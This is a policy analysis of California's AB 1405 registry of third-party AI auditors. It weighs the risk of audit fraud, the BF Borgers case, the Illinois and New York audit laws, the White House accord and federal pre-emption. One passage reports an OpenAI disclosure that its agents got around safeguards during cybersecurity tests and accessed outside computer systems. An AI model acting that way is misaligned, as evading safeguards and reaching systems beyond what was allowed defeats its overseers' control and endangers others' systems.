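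Getting an investigator to ask questions is difficult. The audited companies have the reports, but a manager who wanted a clean audit has no reason to check whether it was too easy. A company that bought the audit to find its weaknesses might well notice that no auditor ever logged in. The audit firm's employees know the most, and some may complain, but a small firm might have only two or three people who know, all of whom depend on the income.

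Outsiders would need more luck to notice. An insurer that asked several clients for their audits might see the same figures in two reports. A new auditor might find that the system it was examining couldn't have produced last year's results. Competitors might be suspicious of the firm's low prices, but those are weak evidence. If one of the audited developers also had to be audited in Illinois, that state's Attorney General and emergency management agency could read the Illinois report. They might then notice that it contradicted the California audit, but only if somebody in California showed them that one.

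A lawsuit could also expose the firm, though only after somebody has been hurt. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization warned in a July 2025 analysis that auditors could become witnesses or co-defendants if a party challenged their work as incomplete or inaccurate. That risk should deter careful firms from cutting corners, but it is less likely to deter a firm whose owner expects to close it before anyone sues.

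If the fraud came out and a court counted each report as one violation, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be $100,000, compared with the $2 million the firm took in from those audits. A court might count more violations, and it could also order refunds, which would be a much bigger threat. The penalty, refunds and removal from the registry could together put the firm out of business, but only if the agency or a prosecutor pursued the case.

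### The BF Borgers case

Something similar happened in financial auditing, on a larger scale. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systemic failures to follow the PCAOB's standards. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients used the firm's audits or reviews in more than 1,500 filings, at least 75% of which relied on work that didn't meet the standards.

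The SEC found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented the papers as new. They recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely showed that Borgers and a second reviewer had checked the work. Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024), so one person was supposed to be in charge of hundreds of clients.

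The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both also accepted permanent bans, effective immediately, from practising before the SEC as accountants. In its announcement, the SEC credited its staff with shutting the firm down but didn't explain what first made them suspicious.

BF Borgers faced far more scrutiny than an AI auditor will under AB 1405. Investors and regulators could read its opinions in public filings, and the PCAOB inspects firms with that many listed clients every year. The misconduct still lasted at least two and a half years. One case isn't enough to tell how common such fraud is, and most audit firms have more than one partner who could object. But it is hard to see why a similar firm would be caught sooner in California, where the reports can stay private and there will be no inspections.

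The penalties would also be weaker. BF Borgers and its owner paid $14 million, or roughly $9,300 for each of the 1,500 filings. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be $3.75 million, about a quarter as much, if a court counted each filing as one violation. The SEC's ban also applied to Borgers personally. AB 1405 lets the agency remove the registered auditor, which will usually be a firm, but gives it no express power to keep the firm's owner from starting another.

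## Whether California should register auditors before requiring audits

Supporters of AB 1405 mostly see the registry as groundwork for later audit mandates. Opponents reply that California is organising a profession before deciding that it needs one. Both sides assume that the registry comes first, which was a fair description in 2025. But several audit duties now have their own dates, and some fall before the registry has to open.

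| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for six AI companies to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois starts requiring annual audits of large frontier developers |
| 1 January 2029 | First child safety audits of companion chatbots fall due in California, and the agency must have the registry open |

### AB 1018, the mandate that failed

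AB 1018, also by Bauer-Kahan, would have given AI auditors more work than any other California bill. It dealt with automated decision systems, which is software that organisations use to score, classify or recommend people when making decisions about jobs, housing, loans, medical care and the like. Early versions would have required third-party audits of these systems, whether they were used by a landlord or a county benefits office.

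The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1018* show that legislators dropped the audits long before the bill failed and replaced performance evaluations with impact assessments, in which a developer examines its own system. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) reports that only remnants of the audit rules were left by September 2025, such as a developer's duty to give an auditor the information needed for a comprehensive audit. Assembly staff still counted AB 1018 among the audit bills in July 2026, perhaps because of those remnants.

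Bauer-Kahan paused the bill that same September to allow more talks with interested groups and the governor's office, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). The last draft, dated 28 August 2026, also dropped the impact assessments, leaving mostly the rights to learn that software had played a part in a decision, correct wrong data and appeal. The bill was waiting for a Senate vote on 30 August. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, lists it as dead in its *Bill Tracker* after it missed the end-of-session deadline. The two-year session is over, so reviving AB 1018 would require a new bill.

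Cost is probably part of why legislators found it easier to regulate auditors than to require audits. Public bodies use the kind of software AB 1018 covered, so they would have had to comply too. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterward, and the State Water Board feared that the bill's definition would cover its Excel workbooks. These estimates were for the whole bill, not just the audits, and agencies that dislike a bill have reason to estimate high. Still, an audit mandate as wide as AB 1018's would have imposed costs on almost every department, while AB 1405 requires the state to pay for only a registry.

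### The Illinois mandate

Illinois has already passed an audit requirement, though for a much smaller group of companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, applies to large frontier developers, with the same thresholds as SB 53. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and the internal controls behind it. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

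The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor mostly compares the developer's conduct with its own promises. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for the developer's safety framework have been given enough authority, and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to two state offices. The developer decides what to redact. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

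Illinois put its requirements for auditors in the audit mandate itself instead of creating a registry. They include demonstrated competence and technical expertise in frontier model safety, which on paper is more than California requires for registration. But no official checks this expertise before the audit, and it is unclear who has it. In a Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Malackowski and Malackowski objected that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This slightly exaggerates, since organisations like METR already do related work, but few if any combine expertise in frontier model safety with experience of formal compliance audits.

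An audit that checks only for compliance with Illinois law is not a covered AI audit, so the auditor doesn't need to register in California. But the two states' rules on safety frameworks are so similar that most developers will probably want one audit for both. From 2029, a combined audit will need a registered auditor.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The earliest deadline comes from the federal government. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) WilmerHale says the federal vision that company executives endorsed in Washington that week favours self-regulation over government oversight.

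Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor in December won't know everything the auditor should check until a month later. This sequence is the opposite of California's. The December deadline will be an early test of whether companies can find suitable auditors at short notice.

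The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment more than a penalty. AB 1405 won't affect these audits before 2029. After that, an audit against the federal standards alone probably wouldn't need a registered auditor, but the auditor might well examine the same controls that SB 53 makes necessary.

### The supporters' argument in four claims

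AB 1405's supporters emphasise different things, but their statements fit together into one argument:

1. More AI systems will need outside audits.
2. Buyers can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one.
3. Minimum rules for auditors make audits better.
4. A market of competent auditors takes years to build, so the state should begin early.

California is right to start with the registry only if all four claims are at least partly true. If audits turn out to be the wrong tool, for example, it hardly matters how long good auditors take to train.

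### Will more systems need audits?

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois mandate, arguing that new standards are needed as their systems become more capable, according to MLex (2026). They also backed AB 1405 and SB 813. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require the assessments and set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He thought that without federal action, California could help "establish the rules of the road".

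A recent disclosure by OpenAI helped the supporters' case. The company said its agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computer systems, which it called a "warning shot". A developer's assurances about its agents are less credible if those agents can surprise it. Deb (2026) argued more generally, in a letter for Omidyar Network, that AI has developed much faster than public oversight of it.

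The Business Software Alliance thinks audits are the wrong tool. In its August 2025 letter against the earlier draft, it proposed that companies with high-risk systems run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments instead. For example, a bank that develops a loan-scoring model would write down who might be harmed, test for that harm and record its response. Companies already do this for privacy, so they could start soon, without waiting for a new auditing profession to develop.

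The weakness of an impact assessment is that the bank evaluates itself. Even if the assessment is excellent, an outsider who reads it can't tell whether the bank ran the tests it describes. A law can also require both impact assessments and audits. SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to assess the risks to children, then requires an outside auditor to check, among other things, how the operators tested the measures they took in response. Impact assessments have also been hard to pass into law. The Consumer Technology Association and the American Staffing Association were among the groups that still opposed AB 1018 after legislators replaced its audits with impact assessments.

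The alliance also doesn't speak for all its members on this. Its letter listed OpenAI, which supported the law a year later, and EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, which could expect to gain work from it.

Supporters are probably right that more companies will need audits, but few are required to have one so far. The Illinois law and the White House accord together apply to perhaps a dozen companies, and SB 1119 exempts smaller operators until 2032. Without something like AB 1018, most early work for registered auditors will have to come from companies that choose to buy an audit.

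### Can a registry help buyers judge auditors?

Oakland Privacy hoped the registry would help companies find qualified auditors. A clinic that has never bought an audit could use it to get a list of firms, see which California laws each one covers and look up a phone number, but the registry may not show whether a firm is qualified.

One of the California Chamber of Commerce's main objections to the 2025 draft was that registration wouldn't ensure auditors were qualified. *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (Citizen Portal, 2025), a machine-written summary of a Senate hearing, reports the Chamber's view that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and to distrust. If a weak firm can register as easily as a good one, being on a state list makes it look better than it is. At the same hearing, a founder of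 the Transparency Coalition compared the bill with financial auditing, which gives the public confidence in companies' accounts. But that confidence depends on licences and inspections, which AB 1405 doesn't require.

Supporters point to the no-endorsement notice on the agency's website, but a buyer who sees only an auditor's advertisement will miss it. A hospital's purchasing department could easily overestimate what such a scheme involves, as even Deb, an informed supporter, did. Deb's letter supporting AB 1405 describes "independent, qualified, and accredited experts" who would verify AI systems, but the bill doesn't require auditors to have any accreditation. Deb probably had the more selective auditors of SB 813 in mind.

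This objection applies almost as much to the enacted law as to the draft, because the August 2026 rewrite added rules of conduct but no competence test for registration. The agency could partly address the objection by publishing the names of firms it has removed from the registry.

### Are minimum rules worth having before there are standards?

In 2025 the Business Software Alliance argued against the bill on the grounds that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. The lack of a conduct framework, however, is a reason to write one, and the enacted law does a fair amount of this with its rules on self-review, conflicts of interest and competence. Opponents could reasonably say that the framework is thin, but they couldn't reasonably argue both that auditors need rules and that California shouldn't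 write any.

The alliance's argument about technical standards is better. It feared that AB 1405 and AB 1018 together would bypass international bodies, which normally do years of research before settling on a standard. If thousands of companies had needed an audit by a fixed date, someone would have had to define a good audit quickly, and the definition might have been unique to California. That risk shrank when AB 1018 lost its audit requirement. AB 1405 directs auditors to use widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, so they can adopt an international standard once it is available. In September 2026, David London, the alliance's head of state government relations, made a milder form of the objection, telling MLex that California should build on national and international work instead of creating a separate regime.

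Both sides are more confident about whether minimum rules improve audits than the evidence justifies. Gujarat's pollution auditors needed regular recertification, which is stricter than AB 1405, and false reports were still common until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. So rules like AB 1405's are unlikely to be enough by themselves. They could still help with enforcement, because the agency needs rules in place before it can remove auditors for breaking them.

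### What SB 1119 gained and lost

SB 1119 has a fallback audit section for use if AB 1405 failed. It shows roughly what California would have done about child safety auditors without a registry. The text is on GovBuddy.

| Subject | Fallback without AB 1405 | Version in force, with AB 1405's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Auditor and operator may not hold any financial interest in each other | Barred if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
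| Pay that depends on the result | Expressly banned | Probably fails the same general test |
| Auditing one's own work | No express ban | Banned if the auditor's part in it was material |
| Competence | Auditor must have demonstrated competence | Team must collectively have the expertise |
| Lead auditor's signature | Certifies the results under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
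| People on the audit and their conflicts | Listed in the report | No such requirement |
| Oversight of auditors | No special system | Registration, complaints and removal |

The registry subjected child safety auditors to oversight and barred them from checking their own work. In exchange, the audits lost several specific safeguards. The most important is probably the perjury clause, because a lead auditor who could go to prison for a false certificate has a strong reason to insist on running the tests. The official digest of SB 1119, which CalMatters reproduces, still mentions the clause, so a parent who reads only the digest would think it was in force.

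The fallback version's rules on auditors apply "subject to any more stringent laws", so legislators could have kept them alongside AB 1405's and let the stricter rule apply. Perhaps they wanted to spare auditors two sets of rules. But their choice shows a risk in writing general rules first, because legislators may rely on them in later mandates even where they are weaker. Illinois had no general rules to rely on, and wrote a competence requirement that fits frontier AI.

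### How long a market takes to build

The Business Software Alliance opposed a draft that would have started in 2027, and saw no guarantee that AI auditing would be ready by then. Senators moved the date to 2029, which is the best reply to that objection. Two more years should be enough for some standards to mature and for auditors to learn from the first audits under the Illinois law.

It is less obvious that the registry itself helps build the market. AB 1405 does not train auditors, fund them or give them clients before 2029. Audit firms hire when they expect customers, and those customers are coming from elsewhere. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins, so some of this work could start in 2027. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right,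 firms will have been selling audits for two years before California registers any auditors.

The registry could help sooner if the agency published its regulations early. A firm deciding in 2027 whether to hire a biologist would want to know whether California will require one, and a firm that also sells consulting would need to know which clients it will have to give up. These decisions take time, and knowing the rules a year or two ahead would make them easier.

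Supporters can also argue that starting too early costs less than starting too late. If no broad audit mandate ever comes, California will have paid, partly out of auditors' fees, for a list of firms that sell voluntary audits. If a mandate comes before anyone has written rules for auditors, companies could spend far more on audits that no one should trust. This argument is fairly persuasive, but it supports early rules more than it supports a ban on unregistered auditors. California could have published rules of conduct and opened a voluntary registry, then added the ban when the first mandate took effect.

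### New York City required audits without a registry

New York City requires audits without first registering auditors. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't be someone who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but doesn't have to pass an exam or report anything to the city.

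The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects its members, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool picks 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in American discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that scores lower.

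In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers make that decision themselves, and outsiders can't check it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether there should have been one.

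Nearly all the audits that employers posted had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the posted audits probably overrepresent good results, because an employer with a bad result had good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law didn't apply.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies thought their tools were exempt. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and vendors. People disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and four kinds of auditor offered different services. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the low numbers in *Null Compliance* fit this account.

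In a December 2025 review, the state comptroller's auditors found far more potential violations than city staff had. They also reported that the city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and that three quarters of their test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the right department.

If New York had first opened a registry like California's, it would have helped with the confusion over who was a legitimate auditor, and rules on competence might have made the services more alike. But the auditor's qualifications were irrelevant for the 373 employers with no posted audit. A registry wouldn't have widened the definition, given auditors access to data or made the city look harder for violations. The city also didn't need a registry to start a market, since several firms began selling bias audits because of the law.

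New York's experience is a weak argument for registering auditors first. It better supports clear definitions and active enforcement, whether registration or required audits come first, and AB 1405 has some of the same weaknesses in both areas. A company or its auditor must decide which controls are "necessary" for compliance, much as employers in New York decide whether the law covers their tools. The agency will also depend on complaints, and California shouldn't expect many more than New York got, because a chatbot's user will rarely know that an auditor skipped a test, just as a job applicant rarely knows that software rejected her.

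### Differences between states

The Business Software Alliance's remaining worry is fragmentation. The burden looks manageable for now, because the known rules in Illinois and California differ without contradicting each other. One firm could audit a developer for both states and put everything that either requires into a single report. For example, the report would have to name the firm's staff, as Illinois requires, and describe any gaps in the firm's access, as California requires.

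Similar state laws can reduce fragmentation. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and DLA Piper thinks the three states' transparency laws may be becoming a national standard. But registries are harder for states to share than transparency rules. If ten states each set up their own, a small audit firm might have to pay ten fees and follow ten codes of conduct. Virginia and Connecticut already have working groups or pilot programs on auditing and verification, and Gluck expects more states to follow California in 2027.

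### What federal pre-emption could change

The alliance and OpenAI would both prefer a single national law, which Congress could use to override state laws. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to have third-party audits. According to MLex, it would also pre-empt state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about frontier risks. The bill had not advanced by September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

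If Congress passed it in that form, the Illinois audit mandate is the law it would most clearly override. AB 1405 might survive because it puts its obligations on auditors, not developers. A developer could argue that a ban on unregistered auditors also places an obligation on developers, because it limits whom they can hire. That argument seems weak, but a court might accept it if the federal law had its own rules for auditors.

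AB 1405 could also remain in force but lose much of its purpose, because it covers only audits tied to state law. If the federal act displaced SB 53, a developer's safety framework would no longer be a matter of state law, and an auditor who checked it would no longer need to register. The United States could then require audits of every large frontier developer, most of which are based in California, while almost none of the auditors would have to register there.

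The rest of the registry's work would continue. The FRONTIER Act, as MLex describes it, would probably leave SB 1119 and California's employment and privacy rules alone, since child safety audits of chatbots have little to do with frontier risk. A broader federal law could override more state rules. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its mandate seven months later.
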